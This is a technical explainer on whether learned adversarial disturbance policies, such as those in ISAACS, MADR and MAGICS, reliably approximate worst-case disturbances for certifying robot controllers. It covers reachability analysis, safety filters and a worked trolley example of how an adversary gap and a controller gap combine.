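# Do learned adversarial disturbance policies reliably estimate the worst case for safety certification?

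## Worst-case disturbances and what it means to certify a controller

A learned adversary, or learned disturbance policy, is a program trained by trial and error in simulation to choose gusts, pushes or other disturbances that make a machine's controller fail. Engineers use such programs to make controllers more robust during training and to test them afterwards. Surviving a good adversary suggests that a controller is safe, but a safety certificate must cover every disturbance within a declared range, including those the adversary never learned to produce. How far the test can support certification therefore depends on how close the adversary comes to the true worst case.

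Most of the vocabulary can be illustrated with a dog-sized, four-legged robot crossing a room while somebody tugs at its body. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked with two commercial robots of this kind in *Gameplay Filters*.

### The parts of the problem

The state, x, is the list of numbers that fixes the robot's condition at one instant: where its body is and how it tilts, the angle of every joint, and how fast each of these is changing. For these robots the list has 36 entries. The controller is the policy that reads the state and picks an input u, here 12 numbers for the joints of the legs. A disturbance, d, is any input that the controller does not pick. In this case it is a force on the torso of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The disturbance set, D, contains every disturbance the designers count as possible. Time advances in ticks, and the dynamics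 give the next state from the present one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

where f stands for the physics, or for a simulator of it.

Besides pushes, D can include wind, ground friction, manufacturing tolerances, variation in the motors and errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, according to Nguyen and colleagues. It can also include flaws in the model. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) studied a small race car with five state variables (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle). They added a bounded error to the rate of change of each variable, so that d represented whatever their equations got wrong. The designer has to specify D, because no instrument can measure it. Nguyen and colleagues treat this specification as part of the robot's operational design domain, the conditions under which its operator promises the public that it will work.

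The failure set, F, which contains the states the system must never reach, is also a design choice. Nguyen and colleagues counted a failure when any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated one of the same robots and counted a failure as soon as a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the floor.

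A function g(x) measures the distance to failure and is negative exactly when x lies in F. For the race car, g is the smallest of the room left before the edge of the road, the gap to the nearest obstacle, and the angle the car can still turn before it is perpendicular to the road. The safety margin of a run is the lowest value of g during that run. Unlike a yes-or-no record of whether the robot fell, the margin distinguishes a comfortable run from a near miss, which gives an optimiser a graded objective.

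### Safety as a game

Not having failed yet is a poor definition of safety. A toppling robot may touch nothing for another half second and still be past saving. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that break no constraint now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Control engineers therefore look for the safe set, Ω, which leaves such doomed states out:

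Ω = { x : there is a controller such that, for every disturbance policy with values in D and at every later time, the state stays out of F }

A disturbance policy is a rule that picks d from the state, much as the controller picks u. In the condition, "there is" comes before "for every", so the same controller must keep the system safe under every disturbance policy. Reversing the order would make the condition far easier to meet, because one could then choose a different controller for each disturbance policy.

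A toy case shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a platform that extends one pace to either side. In the next tick it has to step one pace left or right, and a push also moves it one pace left or right. Stepping in the opposite direction cancels either push, but no single step is safe against both. If the robot steps left and the push also goes left, it ends up two paces from the middle, over the edge. So the middle is outside the safe set, even though a robot standing there has not fallen and could counter any push it knew about beforehand.

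Safety in this sense is a zero-sum game between the controller, which raises the safety margin, and the disturbance, which lowers it. The value V(x) is the margin that the best controller can secure from state x against the worst disturbance policy. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

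The value V of a state is the smaller of its distance from failure and the value of the next state, assuming the controller's best input and the most harmful disturbance in response to that input. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

On the platform, g is 1 in the middle, 0 at the edge and −1 one pace beyond the edge. Whichever way the robot steps, the worst push moves it to where g is −1, so the value of the middle in a one-tick game is min{1, −1} = −1. If the push came first and the robot could respond to it, the value would be 1.

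Because the minimum over d sits inside the maximum over u, the disturbance moves second and may depend on the input just chosen. Real wind does not respond to the control input, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the assumption is still right for a guarantee because one of the possible disturbances "will happen to be the worst possible given the chosen control", and the guarantee has to cover that one. However, a disturbance strategy may respond only to present and past inputs, not anticipate future ones, so it has to respond identically to two control plans until they diverge.

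*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that in continuous time the standard theorems need two extra conditions to handle the boundary, where V is exactly zero. One concerns the range of motions the disturbance can cause, and the other concerns whether the failure set includes its own edge. In one counterexample, the system drifts towards a single forbidden point, and the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right. V is zero at the start, so the older theorem implies that the controller loses. Yet the controller can always avoid the point by waiting until the disturbance has nudged the system off the line towards it, then pushing the same way. The paper adds that practitioners need not worry about this for now. The issue also does not affect the comparison of learned and true worst cases.

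V assumes the best possible controller, but certification usually concerns an existing one. An existing controller's action in each state is fixed, so the maximum over u drops out and only the disturbance can vary. The lowest margin the disturbance can force on this controller is the worst-case margin, and a disturbance policy that attains it is a best response. A robot can start inside the safe set and still fall if its controller is worse than the best one.

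Oh and colleagues carried out this calculation for a pendulum balancing upright under a sideways force, a system with two state variables, angle and angular speed. They fixed the controller's action at each point of a grid and computed the best response numerically. The same calculation was not possible for their walking robot.

### Why grids give out

The grid method lays a grid over all possible states and uses g(x) as the first guess for V at each point. It then sweeps through the grid repeatedly, replacing each entry with the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, computed from the current entries for the states one tick ahead. Entries can only fall. Points from which the disturbance can force a failure in one tick turn negative first, followed by points from which it can force the system into those, and so on outwards until a sweep changes nothing. Reachability analysts call the negative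 region the backward reachable tube, which is the complement of the safe set.

Even this "exact" solution is an approximation. Its error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact solution would require infinitely fine steps in space and time. For systems that jump between modes of motion, as a leg does when its foot strikes the ground, the exact problem is undecidable in general.

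The main obstacle is the size of the grid, because n state variables with M points along each axis need Mⁿ points. A 2026 textbook, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the counts for 101 points per axis as 10,201 for two variables, more than a hundred million for four, and more than a trillion for six, which would fill several terabytes even without a stored control law. Hsu and colleagues solved their five-variable car problem on a grid of about 91 million points, or roughly 39 per axis. They used the software library *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) and put the practical limit at six variables.

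Faster hardware has not raised that limit much. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a solver for graphics processors that handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. With four variables, it takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds at 51, which is too slow for their target of 30 solutions a second. They write that the exponential growth is unchanged and that "we only move the constants". *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, an October 2026 dissertation, still gives five or six variables as the usual limit.

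Nguyen and colleagues estimate that an accurate model needs 12 variables for a flying drone and 30 to 50 for a walking robot. For the 36 variables of the robot in the picture, a grid with only two points per axis would be too coarse to be useful, yet it would have about 69 billion points. At the resolution of the race car's grid, the count is around 10^57. Smaller systems also run into this problem. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) had to drop every comparison method that relies on true values when it moved to a ten-variable quadrotor. Some larger systems can be split into small parts that a grid can handle one at a time, but this requires a special structure that robots with many interacting joints generally lack.

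This is why people instead train an adversary, a neural network that learns to find the worst d and needs only a simulator to do so. Learned methods can handle many variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) approximates V for benchmark problems of up to 80 variables. However, these methods lack the guarantee of a grid solver, which checks the disturbances at every point, within its numerical error, whereas a network only estimates the worst one. Hsu and colleagues warn that if a disturbance policy falls short of the worst case, its users may conclude that a state is safe when some other disturbance would have caused a failure.

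### Failure found, no failure found, no failure possible

Reports of safety tests often blur three different claims. Suppose an adversary tugs at the simulated robot in a thousand runs.

If the robot falls even once, the controller is not safe for that model and that D. The recorded sequence of tugs is a valid counterexample however the adversary found it, and anyone can replay it. Finding such a sequence is called falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists falsification as one of three tasks for testers who treat the system as a black box. The other two are finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. None of the three proves that failure cannot happen.

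If the robot never falls, the controller may be robust, or the search may have missed the disturbance that would topple it. Even if the tug can come from only eight directions and change ten times a second, there are about 10^45 possible sequences in five seconds, and random tugging can test only a tiny fraction of them. Nguyen and colleagues note that a random policy's chance of finding the worst case falls exponentially as the number of disturbance inputs grows. A learned adversary searches much more effectively, so its failure to topple the robot is better evidence of robustness. But it can still miss the worst case, and surviving a thousand runs against a poor adversary may be weaker evidence than surviving ten against a good one.

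Only a claim that no failure is possible counts as a certificate, and proving it takes an argument that covers all of D at once. Bansal and colleagues note that verification in general must account for all possible behaviours of a system, which rules out most simulation-based methods. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise treats failure search by sampling separately from formal methods. Formal proofs usually require knowledge of the system's internals, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) observes, while black-box tests can be applied to almost any system, including neural networks, which explains much of their appeal.

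A certificate also holds only for the D and the model it assumes. A proof that no tug of up to 50 newtons can make the robot fall does not cover a tug of 60 newtons, or one of 40 on a wet floor if the model assumed a dry one. Weekly and Bayen warn that when conditions drift from the assumptions, a stale reachable tube becomes "a stale safety guarantee".

Enlarging D makes the minimum in the Isaacs equation run over more disturbances, so V cannot rise and the safe set cannot grow. If D is large enough, no state is safe and every controller fails the test, including one that would have kept a robot walking for years without a fall.

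## How a disturbance policy is trained and used

The usual starting point is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which extended a 2005 method to deep neural networks. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Controllers trained this way often fail on a real machine because its friction and mass never quite match the simulator's. Pinto and colleagues treated such mismatches as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. Nobody can list every possible mismatch, so they trained a second network to choose the forces, and its reward was the negative of the controller's.

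The controller trains for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against the frozen controller, and the two keep alternating. If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to handle only that adversary's disturbances.

Some of the resulting attacks are not obvious. In one task, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole stood straight. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and risked going out of bounds. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

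The reward in these tasks is a total over the whole run. This makes it poorly suited to a safety test, because many good time steps can outweigh a disastrous one.

### ISAACS, step by step

Hsu and colleagues kept the contest but had the two sides compete over the safety margin. Their algorithm, ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), trains three neural networks: a policy for the controller, a policy for the disturbance, and a critic. The critic, Q(x, u, d), estimates the margin that will follow if the controller picks u and the disturbance picks d in state x.

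Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, first trains the controller with no disturbance. The same algorithm then trains an adversary to attack this controller, which stays fixed. This order probably helps because neither network trains early on against an opponent that acts at random. A car that cannot yet steer crashes under any disturbance, so an adversary would learn little from it about which disturbances matter.

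Joint training then proceeds in episodes of up to 200 ticks, or 20 seconds of driving for the simulated race car. At every tick the program stores the state, both inputs, the next state x′ and its distance to failure, g′ = g(x′). The critic learns from these records. For each one, the algorithm computes a target

y = (1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }

and moves Q(x, u, d) towards it. Here u′ and d′ are the inputs that the current policies choose in x′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ were exactly 1, the target would be the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, with the two policies standing in for the maximum over u and the minimum over d. A slowly changing copy of the critic supplies the Q in the target, so that the target does not jump every time the critic changes.

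The discount lets the critic correct a false prediction of failure. For example, an untrained critic might predict a margin of −0.2 everywhere on a stretch of road where the distance to failure is always 0.5. With γ = 1, the target is min{0.5, −0.2} = −0.2, so the error never goes away. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.005 − 0.198 = −0.193, and repeated updates raise the estimate to the correct 0.5.

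However, the discount also raises the estimate for states that do lead to a crash. Suppose the distance is 0.5 until the car crashes and −0.5 from then on. The true value is −0.5 throughout, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted value stays positive until about 70 ticks before the crash, which is seven seconds for this car. The error always makes a state look safer than it is, and it vanishes as γ approaches 1.

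The two policies learn from the same critic but have separate losses, which training makes as small as possible:

controller: −Q(x, ũ, d) + αᵤ log πᵤ(ũ | x)

disturbance: Q(x, u, d̃) + α_d log π_d(d̃ | x)

The tilde marks an input drawn from the policy being trained, while the other input comes from the stored record. A higher predicted margin lowers the controller's loss and raises the adversary's. The logarithms penalise a policy for concentrating on a single action, which keeps both policies from settling on the first defence or attack that works. The weights on the logarithms, αᵤ and α_d, shrink during training.

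If the adversary and the controller share a critic, one error in it can distort the training of both policies. When the critic wrongly rates a push as harmless, nothing steers the adversary towards that push, so the controller gets little practice against it.

In the safety game the disturbance moves second and may respond to the controller's input, but the adversary network that chooses it in ISAACS receives only the state. Hsu and colleagues compensate by updating the critic and the adversary several times for every update of the controller. This gives the adversary time to adapt to the current controller, which should bring it closer to a best response, and keeps the controller from exploiting an outdated adversary. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the adversary adapt faster by giving it a higher learning rate. Its critic updates also account for how both policies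 will react to them, and the paper proves that the method converges, though only locally.

In the original robust adversarial method, the adversary can also converge faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026). The ratio of adversary updates to controller updates therefore has to be tuned.

Training against a single adversary, even a well-matched one, may teach a robot the wrong response. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it, a habit that may unbalance it in still air and adds to the force of a south wind. If the adversary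 then switches to the south, the robot may learn the opposite habit and lose the first, and this cycle can repeat. To address this, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a population of adversaries at once and drew one at random for each run.

ISAACS instead keeps one leaderboard of controllers saved earlier in training and another of saved adversaries. From time to time, it adds the current controller and adversary to their leaderboards, runs several episodes for each new pairing, and records how many end in failure. It then ranks every policy by its overall win rate against the saved opponents and drops the worst from any leaderboard that has grown too long.

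Each training episode draws its adversary from this list with probability proportional to eᵐ, where m is the adversary's total win rate over the saved controllers. For example, an adversary that beats each of four controllers half the time has a total of 2. If three saved adversaries had totals of 2, 1 and 0, they would supply about 67%, 24% and 9% of the episodes. The controller therefore trains mostly against the strongest adversaries but still faces the others, which makes it less likely to lose an old defence. All the adversaries on the list were trained against versions of the same controller in the same training run, so the list lacks any attack that none of them found.

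### MADR: an adversary without a network of its own

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) trains only a value network, V(x, t), and derives the actions of both sides from it, so it needs no adversary network. The value network estimates the value of the safety game from time t to a fixed final time, T. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues object that in methods like ISAACS, a good policy depends on the policy and the critic both learning well at the same time, and that this kind of adversarial training is often unstable.

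This works for systems whose equations of motion have the form

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u + W(x)d

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, a(x) is the motion without any input, and B(x) and W(x) translate the control and the disturbance into changes of state. The gradient, ∇V, lists how much the value would rise or fall with a small change in each state variable. The disturbance is then

d* = the d in D that minimises ∇V(x, t) · W(x)d

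The disturbance d* makes the value V fall fastest. If a gust from the left lowers V and a gust from the right raises it, d* is a gust from the left at full strength. The expression is linear in d, so its minimum is at the edge of D, and a half-strength gust can be optimal only if the strength of the gust doesn't change the expression. The same gradient gives the controller's input, which is the u that maximises ∇V · B(x)u.

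MADR, by Teoh and colleagues, therefore depends on the accuracy of V. It builds on DeepReach, an earlier method that trains the value network to satisfy the continuous-time form of the Isaacs equation. The value at the final time is the distance to failure, and training works backwards from there. This signal is weak on its own, and the network can converge slowly or to a wrong answer. MADR also supervises the network with values computed from simulated runs, or rollouts, taking the controller's side and the disturbance's side in turn.

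For the controller, the procedure picks a random state and time and simulates 100 candidate control sequences, while the disturbance follows the current gradient. A sequence's score is the smallest distance to failure during its simulation. If the simulation stops before T, the value network's estimate covers the remaining time. The procedure keeps the best sequence and tries new candidates similar to it. After ten rounds, the highest score becomes the target value for the starting state.

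The roles then swap, so the control follows the gradient while the search looks for the most damaging disturbance sequence. The lowest score becomes the target. The value network trains on both sets of targets and on the Isaacs equation.

Searching for both sequences at once would be much harder, because the best choice for each side depends on the other. Alternating also lets one side's search correct the other's errors. If the current gradient yields a weak disturbance, the search over controls will return high scores and make the state look safer than it is. The search over disturbances may then find a stronger attack and lower the estimate, but it may also miss one because it tries only a limited number of sequences.

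The method can also work poorly where the gradient is nearly flat, meaning that the disturbance's choice of action barely affects the learned value. Teoh and colleagues found this in chases between two equally capable robots, where the pursuer acts as the disturbance and the evader is safe from most positions. Errors in the learned value grew with the length of the game and weakened the pursuer. The researchers gave the pursuer a second policy for when its action made little difference to the value, which was to stay close to the evader and wait for a better chance. An adversary that controls simulated gusts or pushes could have the same weakness. If it follows a nearly flat gradient when the system is far from danger, it may do nothing to prepare a later attack.

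Teoh and colleagues trained MADR for a drone with 13 state variables in 4.2 hours on one graphics card, and they report more accurate values than those from ISAACS. But MADR needs equations in which the disturbance appears linearly, while ISAACS needs only a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues trained their adversary for walking robots in an off-the-shelf physics engine, which they treated as a black box.

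### Sparring partner, examiner, imagined opponent

A learned adversary can do three quite different jobs, and the damage from a poor one depends on the job.

A disturbance policy can be used to train a better controller. In ISAACS, for example, the adversary learns together with the controller it opposes. If the adversary misses a dangerous disturbance, the controller isn't trained against it and may end up less robust than it could have been. A later test can still expose this weakness before anyone makes a false claim about safety. Training also suffers if the adversary is too strong. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the controller from achieving its task, and that very large forces make learning unstable.

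Training scores are a poor guide to how safe the controller has become. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a controller may score high only because the adversary was weak, or low because the controller itself was weak. They therefore chose their training settings by performance on separate tasks that varied the robot's mass and the friction of its surroundings.

To test a controller, the tester freezes it and trains a new adversary against it. This is easier than training the two together because the controller doesn't change while the adversary learns. Pinto and colleagues did this in 2017. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) repeated the training with ten random seeds for each controller, which is sensible because any single run may settle on a mediocre attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran what they called a "bespoke ultimate stress test". They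 trained a new adversary for each control scheme, then simulated 1,000 games for every pairing of scheme and adversary. All pairings used the same 1,000 starting states, so no scheme could benefit from luckier starts.

People may use such a test to decide whether to deploy a controller, so a missed failure gives them false assurance. Testing at least allows time for many attempts to find failures. If the disturbance policy can apply too much force, people may instead reject a sound controller.

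The third job is inside a running robot. A safety filter is a runtime monitor that overrides an action if it could lead to failure. In the gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues, an ordinary walking policy proposes an action, and the filter first tests it in a simulated match. The simulated robot takes the proposed action for one tick, then switches to a learned fallback controller trained only to keep it safe. The learned adversary disturbs the robot throughout the match, which lasts up to 300 ticks, or three seconds. If the simulated robot reaches a low, stable, four-legged stance without falling, the walking policy stays in control. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. Because the simulation takes time, the filter on the real robots made a decision only every ten ticks.

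Requiring the robot to reach the stance rules out cases where it is still toppling when the three seconds end. Once the robot is in the stance, a simple controller can keep it there. Nguyen and colleagues changed the ISAACS training objective so that the controller must both avoid falling and reach the stance. Under this rule, too short a simulation causes unnecessary interventions rather than missed falls, because the robot runs out of time to reach the stance.

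One simulated match is enough in principle, because a controller that survives the worst disturbance survives all the others. A match takes little enough computation to run on one core of a laptop processor. The filter could use the learned critic's output instead, but that output combines errors about the controller, the physics and the disturbance. In the simulated match, the fallback controller behaves just as it would on the robot, and the simulator supplies the physics. If the simulator is accurate, the only remaining doubt is whether the adversary's disturbance is the worst one.

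That doubt applies only when the simulation finishes safely, because the adversary may have missed a disturbance that would cause a fall. A simulated fall is a valid counterexample, so the alarm is correct for that model. Hsu and colleagues observe that a poor fallback controller, by contrast, only makes the filter more cautious.

Missing a disturbance is most dangerous in this role. The filter runs only one simulated match per decision, starting from the robot's current state, which may have rarely come up in training. Later matches may reveal the danger, but perhaps too late to prevent a failure. Nguyen and colleagues expect their adversary to fall short of the worst case in at least some states, and they advise against relying on the filter alone where a failure would be unacceptable. Hsu and colleagues avoided relying on the adversary at this stage by checking a set that covers every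 disturbance in D.

Researchers have since used imagined adversaries in other settings. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) used MAGICS to build filters for robots that compete with each other, so the adversary represents a hostile rival instead of a gust or a push. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a filter inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions from camera images. D can't naturally be stated in newtons for such a model, so their disturbance alters the model's prediction of what happens next.

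Without limits, such an adversary could push the model into situations that no real disturbance could produce, and the filter would then block safe actions. In one of Seo and Bajcsy's examples, a car can safely drive past an obstacle, but the model implausibly predicts that it will swerve into the obstacle. They therefore confine the adversary to outcomes that seem plausible given their data, in effect estimating D from them.

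## What theory says about a test against a learned adversary

Take a fixed controller π and a fixed starting state. Let M(π, δ) be the safety margin of the run in which the disturbance policy δ opposes the controller. The worst-case margin, W(π), is the lowest M that any disturbance policy with values in D can produce. A minimum cannot exceed any of the numbers it ranges over, so for every δ

M(π, δ) ≥ W(π)

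This line is why a single failure is conclusive for the declared model and D, while a pass is not. If M is negative for any δ, W is also negative, but if M is positive, W can still be anything up to M. A pass proves safety only if the adversary is a best response and the tester knows that it is. Running several adversaries and keeping the lowest margin can bring the bound closer to W, but the tester cannot tell from the results how far above W it still is. Stopping a run early can also overestimate the worst-case margin, because the lowest margin in the first hundred ticks cannot be below the lowest margin in the whole run.

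Different adversaries can give very different bounds. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated walking robots by slightly altering what their controllers observed, and scored each controller by its total reward. A conventionally trained controller for a four-legged robot scored about 5,400 undisturbed and 5,300 under random noise. Its score fell to −1,400 under SA-RL and −3,100 under PA-AD, two attacks that train an adversary by reinforcement learning. On a one-legged robot, PA-AD was the weaker attack, cutting the score to 823 while SA-RL cut it to 79. A tester who chose PA-AD because it was stronger on the first robot would have reported a score for the second about ten times higher than the one SA-RL found.

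Researchers who study games such as poker face the same problem when they measure a policy's exploitability, which is its performance against a worst-case opponent. Computing it exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games. In large games, the opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent, but the estimate is only a bound because the exact value can't be computed.

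### A controller that passes the wrong test

A trolley on a short track is simple enough to work through by hand. Its position changes by

x(t+1) = x(t) + u + d

and it fails when it is more than 1 from the middle, so the distance to failure is g(x) = 1 − |x|. It starts at 0. The disturbance can push by up to 0.3 in either direction. The controller tries to undo half of the displacement, u = −0.5x, but its motor can push only 0.2 to the left and 0.4 to the right.

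Suppose training has produced an adversary that always pushes left with full strength, and compare it with one that always pushes right:

| Step | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −0.56 | 0.65 |
| 5 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | −0.59 | 0.85 |
| 7 | −0.60 | 0.95 |
| 8 | −0.60 | 1.05 |

Under the left push, the trolley settles at −0.6, where the controller's push of 0.3 cancels the disturbance. This leaves a seemingly comfortable margin of 0.4. Under the right push, the controller needs a push of 0.225 at step 2 but can supply only 0.2. The trolley then moves another 0.1 to the right each step and leaves the track at step 8. A test that used this adversary but stopped after seven steps would measure a margin of 0.05 and pass the controller.

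The full push to the right is the best response. If two trolleys receive the same push, the one further right stays further right, because the controller never removes more than half of the difference between them. Every possible sequence of pushes therefore keeps the trolley between the positions in the two columns of the table. Over eight steps, the worst-case margin is −0.05.

With a limit of 0.2 on the disturbance, the controller is safe forever. Under the right push, the trolley now settles at 0.4, where the motor can just cancel the push, leaving a margin of 0.6. With a limit of 0.21 the controller fails again, but the trolley moves only 0.01 per step and needs 65 steps to leave the track. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.2, a test with a limit of 0.3 rejects a safe controller, although the failure it finds is real for the D that the tester declared.

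### Two gaps with opposite signs

A tested margin can differ from the true value of the safety game for two reasons. The adversary gap, M − W, measures how far the adversary falls short of a best response. The controller gap, V − W, measures how far the controller falls short of the best one. Neither can be negative. Subtracting one from the other removes W:

M(π, δ) − V = adversary gap − controller gap

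For the trolley, V over eight steps is 0.2. No controller with this motor can stop a full right push from moving the trolley 0.1 to the right per step, so the trolley reaches at least 0.8. A controller that pushes left from the first step, and eases off when the trolley nears the left end, can hold it to 0.8 whatever the disturbance does, though even this controller fails after ten steps. The controller under test has W = −0.05, so the controller's gap is 0.25. The test with the left-pushing adversary measures 0.40, so the adversary's gap is 0.45. The measured value exceeds V by 0.40 − 0.20, which equals the difference between the two gaps, 0.45 − 0.25.

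The gaps can also cancel. If the adversary pushes right with a steady 0.267 instead of 0.3, the trolley reaches 0.8 at step 8, and the measured margin is 0.2, exactly the value of the game. Each policy is still off by 0.25, and a slightly harder push would make the controller fail, but someone comparing the two numbers might conclude that both policies are perfect.

A match with the exact solution is therefore weak evidence, but a mismatch shows a minimum for how far off the adversary or the controller is. If the measured margin is above V, the adversary gap is at least as large as the difference. The left-pushing adversary gave a margin of 0.40 where V is 0.20, so it misses the worst case by at least 0.20. If the measured margin is below V, the controller is worse than the best one by at least the difference. Measuring the adversary gap itself requires holding the controller fixed and solving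 for the adversary's best response to it, which is feasible on the small systems where researchers have computed exact solutions.

The two gaps also explain Hsu and colleagues' point that a weak fallback controller only makes a safety filter cautious, while a weak adversary makes it wrong. The filter should intervene when W is negative for the robot's actual fallback controller. If the controller gap is large, W is negative in some states from which a better controller could recover, so the filter should intervene early. If the adversary gap is large, M can be positive even though W is negative.

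The robot's safety depends on W, but the formula compares M with V. A weak controller's gap therefore does not offset a weak adversary's, even though the two gaps have opposite signs in the formula.

### Does training find the best response?

Once the controller is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its reward is the negative of the controller's. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* for disturbances that alter the controller's actions by up to a fixed amount.

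They define an update that replaces the value of each state and action with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the most harmful alteration. They prove that repeating this update from any initial guess converges to the controller's worst-case value. Their values are sums of rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a discounted safety margin.

The proof requires the exact minimum over all alterations at every update. In their practical algorithm, Nie and colleagues search for it by projected gradient descent, which changes the alteration in small steps that lower the value and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the limit. If the search stops short of the minimum, the value it returns is too high, which makes the controller look better than it is. These errors can build up from one step to the next. If every search misses by up to e, the final value can be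 too high by up to γe/(1 − γ), or 99e for a discount factor γ of 0.99. The neural network adds approximation errors, which can raise or lower the value.

Searching in small steps can also miss a failure. Suppose the trolley's adversary pushes with a constant strength c, and training adjusts c a little at a time to lower the margin over eight steps. The margin is 1 at c = 0 and falls in both directions, to 0.40 at c = −0.3 and to −0.05, a failure, at c = 0.3. If training starts slightly below zero, it moves to c = −0.3 and stays there, because every slightly weaker push gives a larger margin. To reach the failure, it would have to go back through c = 0, raising the margin to 1 on the way.

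Restarting from random values of c would solve this toy problem after a few attempts. But an adversary network has thousands of weights, and a tester cannot count the local optima where training could get stuck. Agreement between several training runs is reassuring, but they may all be stuck in the same local optimum.

When both sides train, the usual guarantee is weaker still. Li and colleagues proved that a controller trained against an adversary close to the strongest one approaches a first-order stationary policy, where the slope of its worst-case score with respect to its weights is zero. Their bound on the average squared slope has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K training steps and another, proportional to the adversary's remaining error, that does not shrink however long the controller trains.

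Their proof assumes that the adversary's problem is locally strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl near the solution, with a single lowest point. The proof also covers attacks on what the controller observes, not pushes on its body. Still, the experiments suggest that a stationary policy can be far from the best one. On a simulated running robot, the controller trained against strong adversaries did far better under attack than the conventional controller, but when undisturbed it scored 1,412 to the conventional controller's 5,048. Li and colleagues argue that a single policy could in theory do well both with and without attacks. They attribute the shortfall to the strongest adversaries, which they say create extra points where training gets stuck. If so, a strong training adversary is a cause of the controller gap.

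### What MAGICS guarantees

MAGICS, by Wang and colleagues, proves that the whole training process, including the critic, converges to a strict local minimax equilibrium. At such a point, the slope of the game's score is zero in both players' weights. Any small change to the adversary's weights weakens the attack, and any small change to the controller's weights makes the controller worse once the adversary has adjusted to it.

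The theorem begins by supposing that such an equilibrium exists for the three networks. It then makes these assumptions about the training:

- The slopes that training follows change smoothly with the weights, and the critic's slope stays bounded.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would qualify.
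- The critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the controller's, so that from the two players' point of view the critic eventually almost stands still.
- The noise in the estimated slopes averages to zero.

Under these conditions, there are a finite ratio τ* and a neighbourhood of the equilibrium such that the three networks converge to the equilibrium with probability one if training starts inside the neighbourhood and the adversary's learning rate is more than τ* times the controller's.

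Wang and colleagues also show that a high enough ratio makes the other stationary points unstable. A stationary point can be one where the adversary's slope is zero but its attack is at a peak of weakness, for example, and a tiny disturbance of the weights is then enough to move training away from it. This removes one way of getting stuck. It does not remove the trolley's problem, because an attack that no small change can improve is exactly what the theorem accepts as a solution. (The left-pushing adversary is held in place by the limit on its strength instead of a zero slope, but the effect is the same.)

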